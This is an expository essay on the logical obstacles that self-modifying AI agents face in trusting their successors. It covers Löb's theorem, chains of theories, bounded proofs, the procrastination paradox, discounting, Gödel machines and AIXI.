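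Consistency is much weaker than the soundness schema, but it is enough for statements of the form "for all n, a checkable property holds". Goldbach's conjecture is an example, since one can check whether any given even number is the sum of two primes. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved the conjecture although it was false. Some even number would be a counterexample, and checking it would refute the conjecture in Tₙ₊₁, making Tₙ₊₁ inconsistent. Because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, Tₙ also proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. This argument fails for statements of the form "some number has the property", because no single number refutes such a statement when it is false.

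The restriction limits which goals the agents can have. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", formalized as "for every time t, the world has not been destroyed before t". This has the required form if the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation is possible before any given time. Agents with this goal can go on approving successors forever. The goal of eventually pressing a button doesn't have the required form. The target theorem of Fallenstein and Soares, that an action is at least as good as the fallback, would have it if the agent could calculate expected utilities to any desired precision, because a precise enough calculation would then reveal any shortfall. Their model doesn't assume that the agent can calculate them this precisely.

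The agents also lose very little strength. Each theory proves the consistency of the next, which the next cannot prove itself. But logicians often measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and since ordinals cannot decrease forever, all the theories from some point on have the same ordinal. This is a large improvement on the ladder, where every rewrite moves the agent down a rung.

Trust in an endless chain can extend beyond statements about all numbers, but only up to a limit, which Łełyk and Walsh describe using properties stronger than consistency. A theory is 1-consistent if every statement it proves of the form "for every x there is a y such that a checkable property holds" is true. It is 2-consistent if the same is true for statements with one more alternation, "for every x there is a y such that for every z …". Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh had earlier shown that a computer can generate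 an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories, each proving the next one 1-consistent. No such sequence exists for 2-consistency.

The reason is again Gödel's theorem. Suppose there were such a sequence, and write D for the statement that one exists. If we remove T₀, the rest is another sequence of the same kind. T₀ proves that T₁, the first theory of this shorter sequence, is 2-consistent. Adding a true statement of the form "for every x there is a y …" to a 2-consistent theory never causes a contradiction. "For every n there is a proof in Tₙ that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent" is a true statement of this form. So T₀ together with this statement is consistent, and the combination implies D. D therefore implies that D is consistent with a weak arithmetic that all the theories share. This derivation can be carried out in the weak arithmetic itself, so the weak arithmetic together with D would prove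 its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem the two are inconsistent together, so D is false.

Two constructions go beyond this limit, but neither helps an agent much. Albert Visser found an endless sequence of consistent theories, each proving every instance of the soundness schema for the next. These theories are not even 1-consistent, so they prove false statements, as the Procrastination Theorem would suggest. Łełyk and Walsh construct sequences for 2-consistency and beyond in which each theory refers to the next through an indirect description rather than a program that lists its axioms. An agent usually knows its successor by its program, and would have no general proof that the program fits the description.

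### Logics without one of the conditions

The chain of theories keeps all four properties behind Löb's theorem but allows only limited trust. Another approach is to remove one of the properties. Ahrenbach (2024) tried this in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* with the logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists use to describe rational agents.

We can replace □ with B, where Bϕ means "the agent believes ϕ". Necessitation then means that the agent believes every theorem of the logic, and distribution means that it believes what follows from its beliefs. Internal necessitation means that if the agent believes ϕ, it believes that it believes ϕ, which philosophers call positive introspection. If the agent can also consider sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then ϕ", the eleven steps work for belief exactly as they did for proof.

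Löb's theorem makes KD45, the standard logic of belief, inconsistent. One of its axioms is that the agent doesn't believe contradictions, which is equivalent to B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. The agent believes this conditional by necessitation, so by Löb's theorem it also believes that 0 = 1, which contradicts the axiom. Ahrenbach calls this a "crash" and finds that it also happens in S4 and S5, two common logics of knowledge, and in a system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief.

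His remedy is to drop positive introspection. He proposes two logics, which differ in how cautious they require belief to be. Write Kϕ for "the agent knows ϕ". In one logic the agent believes ϕ only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know ϕ:

Bϕ → ¬B¬Kϕ.

In the weaker logic it believes ϕ only if it doesn't know that it fails to know ϕ:

Bϕ → ¬K¬Kϕ.

An agent of either kind can believe that its beliefs are consistent. In return, it may believe something without believing that it does.

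But the remedy doesn't go far enough for knowledge. Both logics keep necessitation and the axiom Kϕ → ϕ, which means that whatever the agent knows is true. Take a sentence L that is equivalent to "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, then L would be true, so the agent would not know L. Hence the agent does not know L. Since this is equivalent to L, we have proved L, and by necessitation the agent knows L, which is a contradiction. This argument, a version of the paradox of the knower, doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like agents has to include self-referring sentences, but his soundness proofs cover only his axioms without such sentences.

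This argument doesn't apply to belief because neither logic contains Bϕ → ϕ. But an agent needs a principle of that kind to rely on its successor's beliefs. An agent that works with formal proofs also can't give up positive introspection. For that agent, positive introspection is internal necessitation, which is a theorem of any theory with enough arithmetic to reason about checking proofs.

Some theories of arithmetic lack the axioms that the usual ways of encoding proofs require. In those encodings, the number for a proof about a proof is far larger than the number for the original proof, so a theory needs axioms that guarantee large numbers. Some theories can add any two numbers but do not prove that any two numbers have a product, and some of these prove their own consistency for a restricted kind of proof. Others lack even the axiom that every number has a successor, and can prove their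 own consistency for ordinary proofs. Such theories can still be strong in other ways. Some prove, suitably rephrased, everything that Peano arithmetic proves of the form "for all n, a checkable property holds".

A self-improving agent probably couldn't make much use of weak arithmetics that prove their own consistency. A theory can prove its own consistency without having the soundness schema. Consistency was so useful in Fallenstein's chain because Tₙ could prove that Tₙ₊₁ would refute any false statement about all numbers. That proof relies on facts about checking computations that weak arithmetics may be unable to prove. The agent would also have to reason about long-running programs using a theory that doesn't guarantee that large numbers exist.

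### Limits on the length of proofs

Every argument so far has allowed proofs of any length, but a real successor has limited time and memory. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that Löb's theorem still applies when the successor can use only proofs up to a certain size.

Write □ₖϕ for "ϕ has a proof of at most k characters". The rules about provability then become rules about length:

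- Distribution: a proof of A → B with a characters and a proof of A with b characters give a proof of B with a + b + c characters, where c is a constant.
- Necessitation: if A has a proof of k characters, then the fact that it does has a proof of E(k) characters. The function E measures how much a proof grows when one encodes it and checks it inside the theory. Internal necessitation has the same cost.
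- Particular cases: to go from a theorem about all numbers to the case of one number k, one has to write down k, which takes about log k characters.

Now let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on the length of proofs. Critch's theorem is that

if T proves, for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then T proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

The limit f must be computable and grow faster than E applied to any multiple of log k. This is a mild condition. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical theorem provers, in which case f only needs to grow faster than log k. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, it has only 333 binary digits, so a successor with a limit of k characters has plenty of room for the argument.

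The proof follows the table for the unbounded theorem, but replaces L with a statement L(k) that T proves equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". Here g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Each step makes the proofs somewhat longer, but for large enough k the total length stays below f(k), so the supposition applies as before.

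Critch's main example is a pair of programs that play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The program FairBotₖ searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is surprising because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and none of them got it right at first.

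Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other when k is large. Let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBotₖ will find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. This follows from the text of the program, so T proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, T proves p(k) for all large k.

Löb's theorem helps these programs because their own search makes the sentence it lets them prove true. An agent that wants to approve a successor doesn't get this benefit. Suppose its theory contained a general axiom that, for every k, anything a successor proves in a proof of at most k characters is true. Let p(k) be the statement "wrecking the laboratory is at least as good as doing nothing", which is the same for every k. By Critch's theorem, the agent's theory would prove that statement.

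For a single fixed limit k, T does prove □ₖϕ → ϕ. Checking every string of up to k characters either finds a proof of ϕ or lets T prove that there is none. But this check amounts to carrying out the successor's whole search in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver left the theory's proofs as they were and changed what the agent may act on. To an ordinary theory he added a new predicate, "is assertible". A sentence is assertible in the philosophical sense if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not this takes the form of a proof in some particular theory. Write ■ϕ for "ϕ is assertible". Weaver's axioms include a principle he calls capture,

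ϕ → ■ϕ,

but not its converse, release, which would be ■ϕ → ϕ. He left release out because it would vouch for all justifications at once, including those that themselves depend on release. He also used intuitionistic logic, so that one cannot assume of a sentence containing ■ that either it or its negation holds.

An example shows why release must be dropped. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If we assume L, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible. This is a contradiction, so we have proved ¬L. With release, if L were assertible, it would be true. We have just refuted L, so it is not assertible. But that is equivalent to L, so we would have proved both L and ¬L. Without release, the argument stops at ¬L and no contradiction follows.

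With these axioms the enlarged theory proves that every one of its own theorems is assertible:

□ϕ → ■ϕ.

The proof goes through a derivation line by line. One axiom is that the other axioms are assertible, capture makes that axiom assertible too, and each rule of inference preserves assertibility. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, since it yields ■ϕ rather than ϕ. Weaver also proved that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged theory doesn't prove any false sentence of arithmetic, or prove that any such sentence is assertible.

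He then gave the agent a new rule that whenever ϕ is enough for an action, ■ϕ is enough too. When the assistant reports a proof of ϕ, M can now infer ■ϕ and act. The rule also works in a case where the simpler policy of accepting "ϕ has a proof" in place of ϕ fails. In this case, M has proved "either ϕ is true or ϕ has a proof" but can't prove either half separately. M can still infer ■ϕ because it follows from either one.

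A successor that acts for itself is harder, as Weaver admitted. Suppose it acts only after proving that its action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible. The first agent can then prove only that this assertibility is itself assertible, which puts a second ■ in front of the goal. So each agent must accept one more ■ than its successor. If the first agent accepts seven, its successor may accept only six, as in the descending sequence that begins at T₇.

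Weaver avoided the countdown by leaving the starting number open. He introduced an endless series of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on, and let the first agent accept κ₁ boxes, its successor κ₂, and so on. The axioms are consistent because ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite number of them, but no ordinary numbers satisfy them all, since counting down by one from an ordinary whole number eventually reaches zero. The agents all use the same theory and can approve one another endlessly, but only by counting down from a nonstandard number. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number", and thought that the problem of delegated action, as it stands, was unlikely to have a standard solution. As an alternative, he proposed letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean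 restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

### Is the definition of trust at fault?

One could also object that there was never an obstacle to remove. The agent already acts on its own proofs without first proving that its theory, T, is sound, so it must believe, on grounds outside T, that what it proves is true of the world. No set of axioms could establish this by itself. If the agent holds this belief about proofs in T, it should not matter who finds them, and the agent could rely on its successor's proofs as much as on its own. A definition of trust under which an agent fails to trust itself would be a bad definition.

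This is convincing for proofs that already exist. An agent that accepts T has no reason to reject a valid proof in T just because another machine wrote it, as with Weaver's assistant. But self-modification requires the agent to approve proofs that nobody has written yet, and the extra belief that T is sound can help only if it affects the agent's decisions. If the agent adds that belief to its axioms and acts on the resulting theory, T′, it can approve successors that use T but not successors that use T′, so its successor must use a weaker theory than its own. If it keeps the belief out of its axioms and doesn't change its verifier, the verifier still rejects the same rewrites for lack of a proof. A defender of the objection can't avoid this by letting both agents think in T′ but accept only proofs in T, because the argument for approving a successor that acts on its own proofs is itself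 an argument in T′, which the agent would have to reject.

The objection is right that Löb's theorem rules out a certain proof, while the designer decides that the agent may not act without one. The designer could instead put the trust assumption in the verifier rather than the axioms. The verifier would then accept an action if ZFC proves the target theorem on the assumption that any action the successor's verifier accepts is at least as good as the successor's fallback. ZFC stays unchanged and, presumably, consistent. The agent can now approve a better suggester because this assumption replaces the missing soundness premise.

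But if the agent with the button uses this verifier, it never presses the button. Under the new assumption, ZFC can prove that waiting is worth at least 1, by the same argument that misled the self-trusting agent, so the verifier accepts waiting at every step. This happens even though the theory is consistent and every proof the verifier checked is correct.

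## Which assumptions let an agent put off a task forever?

An agent that fully trusts its successor's reasoning may put off pressing the button forever. Fallenstein and Soares thought such failures would reach beyond their model, because one can put the reasoning behind them into ordinary words that mention no axioms. The agent wants somebody to press the button, doesn't care when, and reasons as follows:

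1. Suppose I wait.
2. At the next step, either I press, or I will have found an argument that somebody will still press later.
3. Either way, somebody presses the button.
4. So I lose nothing by waiting.

Line 2 correctly describes how the agent works. The mistake is in line 3, which moves from "I will have found an argument that somebody will press" to "somebody will press". This assumes the later argument is correct merely because the agent will have found it. But the later argument is these same four lines, which rely on another argument one step later.

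Let Cₙ be the claim that somebody presses the button at step n or later. Cₙ is true exactly if somebody presses at step n or Cₙ₊₁ is true. Suppose nobody ever presses, but we call every Cₙ true. Each condition still holds on its own, because Cₙ₊₁ is called true. The error shows only when we look at the whole chain of claims and find that it never reaches a press.

Fallenstein and Soares support the claim that the problem is general by pointing out that formal versions of this argument had already shown that two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle fail, one using a sequence of theories and the other using probabilities. The argument therefore doesn't depend on one formalism. But both attempts aimed to let agents trust their successors' reasoning, and the argument also relies on several assumptions about the task.

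### Changing one assumption at a time

The agent fully trusts its successor's conclusions. It has no deadline and no penalty for delay. Its goal is only that something happen at some time. The situation repeats unchanged, and the agent accepts any action that is at least as good as its default, which is to press the button.

To see what each assumption contributes, we need agents with consistent theories, since an inconsistent theory would justify waiting regardless of the other assumptions. Agent n uses the theory Tₙ, from a sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves the next one sound, as in the Procrastination Theorem. Agent n waits if Tₙ proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and otherwise presses. With the button as described so far, every agent waits.

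Suppose now that a press counts only if it happens by step 3. At step 3, waiting is worth 0 and pressing is worth 1. T₃ proves both facts and, being consistent, can't also prove that waiting is at least as good. So agent 3 presses. Agent 2 can prove that agent 3 will either press or act on a proof in T₃ that waiting is worth at least 1. Since T₂ proves T₃ sound, agent 2 concludes that waiting is worth at least 1, and waits. Agent 1 waits for the same reason. The agents still get their utility of 1, because agent 3 presses at the last step that counts.

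A deadline also makes the endless sequence unnecessary. Three agents need only three theories, which they can take from the series of ever weaker theories, all presumably sound. Neither the Löbian obstacle nor the procrastination paradox need therefore arise for a task of known length.

For the other variant, remove the deadline and multiply utility by 0.9 for each step of delay. Pressing at step 1 is worth 1, at step 2 it is worth 0.9, at step 3 it is worth 0.81, and never pressing is worth 0. The equations become

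EU(press) = 1 and EU(wait) = 0.9 · EU(whatever the next agent does).

Expected utility can't exceed 1, so waiting is worth at most 0.9, however capable the next agent is. T₁ proves this, so it can't prove that waiting is worth at least 1, and agent 1 presses immediately.

| Step | No deadline, no discount | Deadline at step 3 | Discount of 0.9 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wait | wait | press, since waiting is worth at most 0.9 |
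| 2 | wait | wait | task done |
| 3 | wait | press, since waiting is worth 0 | task done |
| 4 | wait | task done | task done |
| Utility | 0 if the pattern continues | 1 | 1 |

Discounting also removes the circularity from the equation for an agent that always waits. The equation changes from EU(wait) = EU(wait), which holds for any value, to EU(wait) = 0.9 · EU(wait), which holds only for 0.

A discount can express risk as well as impatience. Marcus Hutter notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that it suits an agent with a fixed probability of surviving each step. If the button has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming for good at each step, waiting is worth at most 0.999999 times as much as pressing now, and a consistent theory that takes this into account will not prove that waiting is as good as pressing. The plain form of the paradox therefore arises only when delay loses nothing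 at all, which is rare in practice.

Agents can approve successors without trusting them completely. In Fallenstein's endless chain of sound theories, each agent trusts its successor's proofs only when they show that something holds for all numbers, and "somebody will press at some step" isn't a statement of that form. The agents in this chain can't put off pressing forever. If nobody ever pressed, the first agent would have waited because of a proof that somebody would, but a sound theory can't prove something false.

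Exact repetition matters less. The test agents use a different theory at every step, and they all wait, because an argument of the same form is available each time. The argument fails if something runs out, as it does for an agent on the ladder, which moves down one rung whenever it waits and presses when it reaches the bottom. Repetition can even protect an agent, because an agent whose program and situation never change can prove that if it waits once, it will wait forever. This protected the agent that used ZFC.

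The designer could also change the rule to require a strict improvement on the default. Waiting would then have to be worth more than 1, which is impossible. But the stricter rule would also reject useful rewrites, because an agent that replaces its suggester and keeps the same default can usually prove in advance only that it will lose nothing.

### What a finite number of steps can show

Avoiding disaster forever and eventually pressing a button are both goals for an unlimited future, but they fail in different ways. A disaster happens at a particular step, so a record of events up to that step proves the failure. No such record can prove that the button will never be pressed, because after a thousand steps without a press, somebody could still press it at step 1,001. Computer scientists call the disaster goal a safety property and the button goal a liveness property.

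Suppose the agents have to protect a leaking dam that will burst at step 4 unless one of them mends it by step 3. Agents 1 and 2 may leave the job to a successor. Agent 3 can calculate that if it waits, the dam will burst whatever later agents do. Because its theory is consistent, it doesn't also prove that waiting is safe, so agent 3 mends the leak. Whenever neglect would lead to a disaster, there is a last agent that can prevent it, and that agent can't justify leaving the job to a successor. If neglect would never lead to a disaster, the agents can put the task off forever and still meet the goal. The weakness of goals that only require avoiding disaster is that an agent can often meet them without doing anything useful.

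Fallenstein and Soares found that discounting can give a much wider class of goals the same checkable form. Instead of a single number for everything that may follow an action, let u(a, t) be the expected utility that the agent receives t steps from now if it takes action a. Each u(a, t) lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite total. With f as the default action, the target theorem becomes

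Σ γₜ · u(a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ · u(f, t),

where both sums run over all steps from t = 0 onwards. In this form it compares two infinite sums. But it is equivalent to the statement that, for all m and n,

γ₀ · u(a, 0) + … + γₘ · u(a, m) + rₘ ≥ γ₀ · u(f, 0) + … + γₙ · u(f, n),

where rₘ is the total of all the weights after step m.

The left side is the suggested action's value up to step m, plus the most value it could add afterwards. The right side is the default's value up to step n. If the target theorem is true, the inequality holds for all m and n, because the left side is at least the action's full value and the right side is at most the default's. Conversely, rₘ shrinks to zero as m grows, so the inequalities together imply the target theorem. Each inequality involves only finitely many steps, since rₘ is the total weight minus the weights up to step m. If the utilities, the weights and their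 total are computable rational numbers, a machine can check any one of the inequalities.

Suppose the steps have weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10, and the button gives a utility of 1 at the step when somebody presses it. The default, pressing now, gives a weighted total of 1. An agent that never presses gets nothing in the first 22 steps, and the weights of all later steps add up to about 0.985. Even if it received the full utility of 1 at every later step, its total would be less than 1. Checking the first 22 steps is therefore enough to refute the false claim that waiting forever is as good as pressing.

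The new target theorem is therefore a statement about all numbers, and agents in Fallenstein's chain of sound theories can rely on their successors' proofs of it. Fallenstein and Soares say this gives a result analogous to their original derivation, with no limit on the number of rewrites, though they omit the details. This approach is the most promising of their partial solutions.

However, the solution changes what the agent wants, by making it care when somebody presses the button, which the original agent didn't. Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that an agent that discounts by a factor of 0.95 per step won't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, and that for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

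Hutter also considers weights that fall more slowly, such as 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k. With these weights, half of the weight remaining at step k goes to the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. But if the weights have a finite total, some finite stretch of the future still counts for almost as much as all of it. Someone who wants civilisation to last indefinitely may not accept that lasting a fixed number of years and then going extinct would be nearly as good.

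### Endless delay without self-reference

An agent can also put something off forever without any reasoning about proofs. Hutter describes an agent that gets a single reward of (k − 1)/k for first taking a certain action at step k. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. If the agent lives for m steps and doesn't discount future rewards, it does best to act at step m. In the limit of an infinite lifetime, it never acts and earns 0.

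In his other example, from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent can earn l days of holiday by first working √l days in a row. If it has 110 days to live, it should work for 10 days and rest for 100, and if it has 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. A "lazy" agent that is immortal keeps postponing its holiday to earn a longer one, so it works forever.

A horizon that moves with the agent can have the same effect. Suppose the agent with the reward of (k − 1)/k looks only two steps ahead. At step 2 it could have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it plans to wait once and then act. At step 3 it could have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) treats this as bad planning because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. The paper avoids the problem by giving the agent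 a fixed lifetime.

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock invented an even simpler case, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, so whatever day we choose to drink it, a later day would be better. No day is best, but drinking it on any day is better than never drinking it.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) discuss several puzzles of this type in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. In one, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. After each day in Hell, God offers him the same deal again before he can go to Heaven. After a hundred deals he is owed 200 days in Heaven, but he accepts every offer, so he stays in Hell forever. They explain that his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

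Their main puzzle, Satan's Apple, doesn't depend on this mistake. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants above all to stay in the Garden of Eden and, after that, to eat as much apple as possible. She may take any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave. She does better to take piece 1, whatever she does about the others, because it gives her more apple and one extra piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same holds for every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

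Arntzenius and colleagues reply that if Eve has to decide about all the infinitely many pieces at once, the better choice about each piece doesn't have to be part of a good overall choice. They accept that if she decides about one piece at a time and is certain that no choice will influence later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. Resolving to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help, because she would still do better to take the next one. She would need to make herself unable to change her mind. They conclude that a perfectly rational person may be ruined because they can't do this.

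In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. A self-modifying agent could hardly use the defence in any case, since it may be able to bind itself by installing a program that stops after a million pieces.

Like most of these cases, the button has what *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls a discontinuity at infinity. A sequence of choices approaches a limit, but the choice at the limit is worth far less than the values of the earlier choices would suggest. Pressing the button at any step is worth 1, while never pressing it is worth 0. In Hutter's first example, the values rise towards 1, but never acting is again worth 0.

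Discounting closes this gap for the button, because the sequence 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on falls towards 0 by itself. In Hutter's example, a discount of 0.9 a step makes acting at steps 3, 4 and 5 worth about 0.540, 0.547 and 0.525, so the agent should act at step 4. The same discount, applied daily, wouldn't be enough for a wine that became 20 per cent better every day, because the wine's discounted value would still rise by 8 per cent a day.

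The agent with the button and the wine drinker wait for different reasons. The drinker is right that a better day lies ahead, and knowing more about the future would not reveal a best day. The agent does have a best plan, which is to press now, but it waits because it falsely believes that waiting is just as good. If it correctly predicted that it would go on waiting, it would see that waiting is worth 0, and it would press.

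A case in a footnote by Arntzenius and colleagues more closely resembles the button problem. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the result, so he is indifferent each time. He always says "0" and wins nothing. Fred is right that no single answer matters, but the agent with the button is wrong at every step to think that pressing it now doesn't matter, because a single press would have been enough.

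Real gains from waiting and misplaced trust can also combine to make agents wait forever. Suppose the test agents receive Hutter's rewards, so that pressing at step k is worth (k − 1)/k, and they wait only if they can prove that waiting is strictly better. Agent k can prove that its successor will either press, for a reward of k/(k + 1), or act on a proof that waiting is worth even more. Either way, waiting is worth more than pressing now, so every agent waits. The stricter rule prevented endless waiting in the original case only because the button offered no reward for delay.

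### Omega-inconsistency and Yablo's paradox

A theory is omega-inconsistent if, for some property, it proves separately for each number that the number has the property, and also proves that some number lacks it. Such a theory can still be consistent, because a single proof can use only finitely many of those separate theorems.

With the original button, the test agents have theories of this kind. T₁ can check the proof that any particular agent acts on, so for each number k it proves that agent k waits. It also proves that some agent presses. If T₁ is consistent, it can't combine the separate cases into a proof that every agent waits. A theory that proves all this is omega-inconsistent and has only nonstandard models, as Yudkowsky reported of the theories in such a sequence.

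An agent with such a theory could not discover the mistake by watching what happens, because T₁ correctly predicts what each agent will do.

The test agents also resemble the sentences in a paradox that the philosopher Stephen Yablo published in 1993. The sentences form an endless list, in which sentence n reads "every sentence after number n is untrue". If sentence 5 were true, every sentence after it would be untrue. Sentence 6 would then be untrue, but it would also be true, because every sentence after it would be untrue. The same argument works for any other sentence, so none of them is true. But then every sentence after number 1 is untrue, which makes sentence 1 true.

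Now suppose the agents had perfect foresight instead of proofs, and each pressed the button exactly if no later agent would. This rule has the same form as Yablo's list, with "agent n presses" in place of "sentence n is true", so no pattern of pressing and waiting satisfies it if the series of agents is endless. If there is a last agent, the rule is satisfied when that agent presses and all the others wait, as the agents with a deadline at step 3 did. An endless series of agents that rely on proofs is also possible, because a proof that a later agent will press doesn't make any agent press.

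## Do Gödel machines and AIXI have the same problems?

If the two problems apply beyond the 2014 model, they should appear first in the Gödel machine, the design most similar to it. Fallenstein and Soares took the target theorem from the Gödel machine.

### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes a machine that starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. The new program may overwrite all of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards, the cost of computation and whatever the designer knows about the environment, with probabilities where necessary.

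The searcher divides its time among short programs that generate proofs. In round i it runs every program whose prior probability P is at least 2⁻ⁱ, and gives it 2ⁱ · P steps. A program with probability 1/8 gets one step in round 3, two in round 4 and 128 in round 10. If some program finds a proof quickly, the searcher finds it too, slower by at most a constant factor, though that factor may be huge. The machine can remove that factor later if it proves that a better searcher is worth installing.

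The machine switches to a new program once it has proved the target theorem:

u(switch now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching).

The value on the right accounts for every better rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, a rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that it is worth more than waiting for another one. If waiting were worth more, the target theorem would be false. But this conclusion requires sound axioms, because a consistent theory can prove a false target theorem.

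Schmidhuber also argues that later rewrites won't ruin the machine, because the proof for the first rewrite has to cover that rewrite's consequences, including all later rewrites. This is a demanding requirement for one proof, and both of Fallenstein and Soares's objections start from it.

### Two objections to the Gödel machine

To approve a rewrite that improves the searcher and keeps the axioms, the machine would need the soundness schema for its own theory, so it faces the Löbian obstacle. The only workaround Fallenstein and Soares mention for Gödel machines is to accept only successors with weaker theories, which they find undesirable.

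The Löbian obstacle also affects one of Schmidhuber's examples. He suggests that the machine might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its searcher is worth the brief time the change takes. A faster searcher finds the same proofs sooner, but this helps only if acting on those proofs is good, and the machine has no general proof that it is.

The second objection concerns the default. In the 2014 model, the default can be a simple action, such as doing nothing, whose value is easy to establish. A Gödel machine's default is to continue its search for rewrites. Suppose a rewrite is provably worth 0.9. To accept it, the machine must prove that continuing the search is worth less than 0.9. If the machine's axioms were inconsistent, the search could find a "proof" in favour of any program, and by luck the machine might install one worth 1. Nobody expects this to happen, but a machine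 that can't prove its own consistency can't rule it out. It therefore can't prove that the rewrite is better than continuing the search, so it rejects the rewrite.

Fallenstein and Soares go too far in concluding that a Gödel machine can't prove any action strictly better than its default. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the best policy is to press a lever over and over, while the machine's initial program begins with a long calculation that earns nothing. Each step of delay loses a reward that no later program can recover, however the machine came to install it. The machine can therefore prove that it should switch at once, even without a proof that its axioms are consistent. Fallenstein and Soares's objection does hold when the unmodified machine might still earn as much reward as the modified one.

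The button with no deadline is such a case. Suppose the initial program does nothing, and one possible rewrite presses the button. Pressing is worth 1, so the target theorem is true only if continuing the search would never lead to a press. Suppose the searcher found a proof of the theorem that didn't depend on the particular step. If the machine ignored the proof, it would find it again later and press the button then. Continuing the search would therefore also be worth 1, which makes the theorem false. So a machine with sound axioms has no such proof, and without one it never presses the button.

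The self-trusting agent of 2014 also didn't press the button, but that was because it proved that somebody would press it later, whereas the Gödel machine can't prove that it won't press it later itself. Schmidhuber offers a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which solves the problem here because no alternative can be worth more than 1. Discounting also solves it.

Schmidhuber acknowledged that, because of incompleteness, even a Gödel machine with unlimited resources must ignore improvements that it can't prove to be useful, and that one can construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. He thought this shouldn't worry us, because if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". He wrote this five years before Fallenstein and Soares raised their objections, and it doesn't answer the first one. Someone who believes the machine's axioms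 would readily approve a faster searcher that uses the same axioms, but the machine can't approve it.

### AIXI has no successor to trust

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is much further from the 2014 model. Its hypotheses are all the programs that take in the agent's actions and return percepts, each of which consists of an observation and a reward. A program of length l has weight 2⁻ˡ, so simple explanations count for more. Write ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) for the total weight of the programs that would return the percepts e₁…eₘ in response to the actions a₁…aₘ. At step t, AIXI chooses the action aₜ that maximises

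Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ),

where each Σ runs over the next percept, each max over the next action, and m is the last step.

AIXI assumes that it will take the best action at each later step, represented by a max in its formula, instead of predicting what it will do. Fallenstein and Soares noticed this assumption. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is simulating the player.

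Neither problem can be stated for such an agent. AIXI uses no proofs and has no action that changes its program, so it has no successor to justify. Nor does it put off a task because of an argument it expects to find later, since it evaluates its plans all the way to step m. If nobody has pressed the button by then, it sees that waiting is worth 0 and presses. (Without a last step or a discount, it could be as lazy as Hutter's immortal agents.)

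The drawback is that AIXI can't consider the possibility that something will change it. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that reasoned like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of AIXI.

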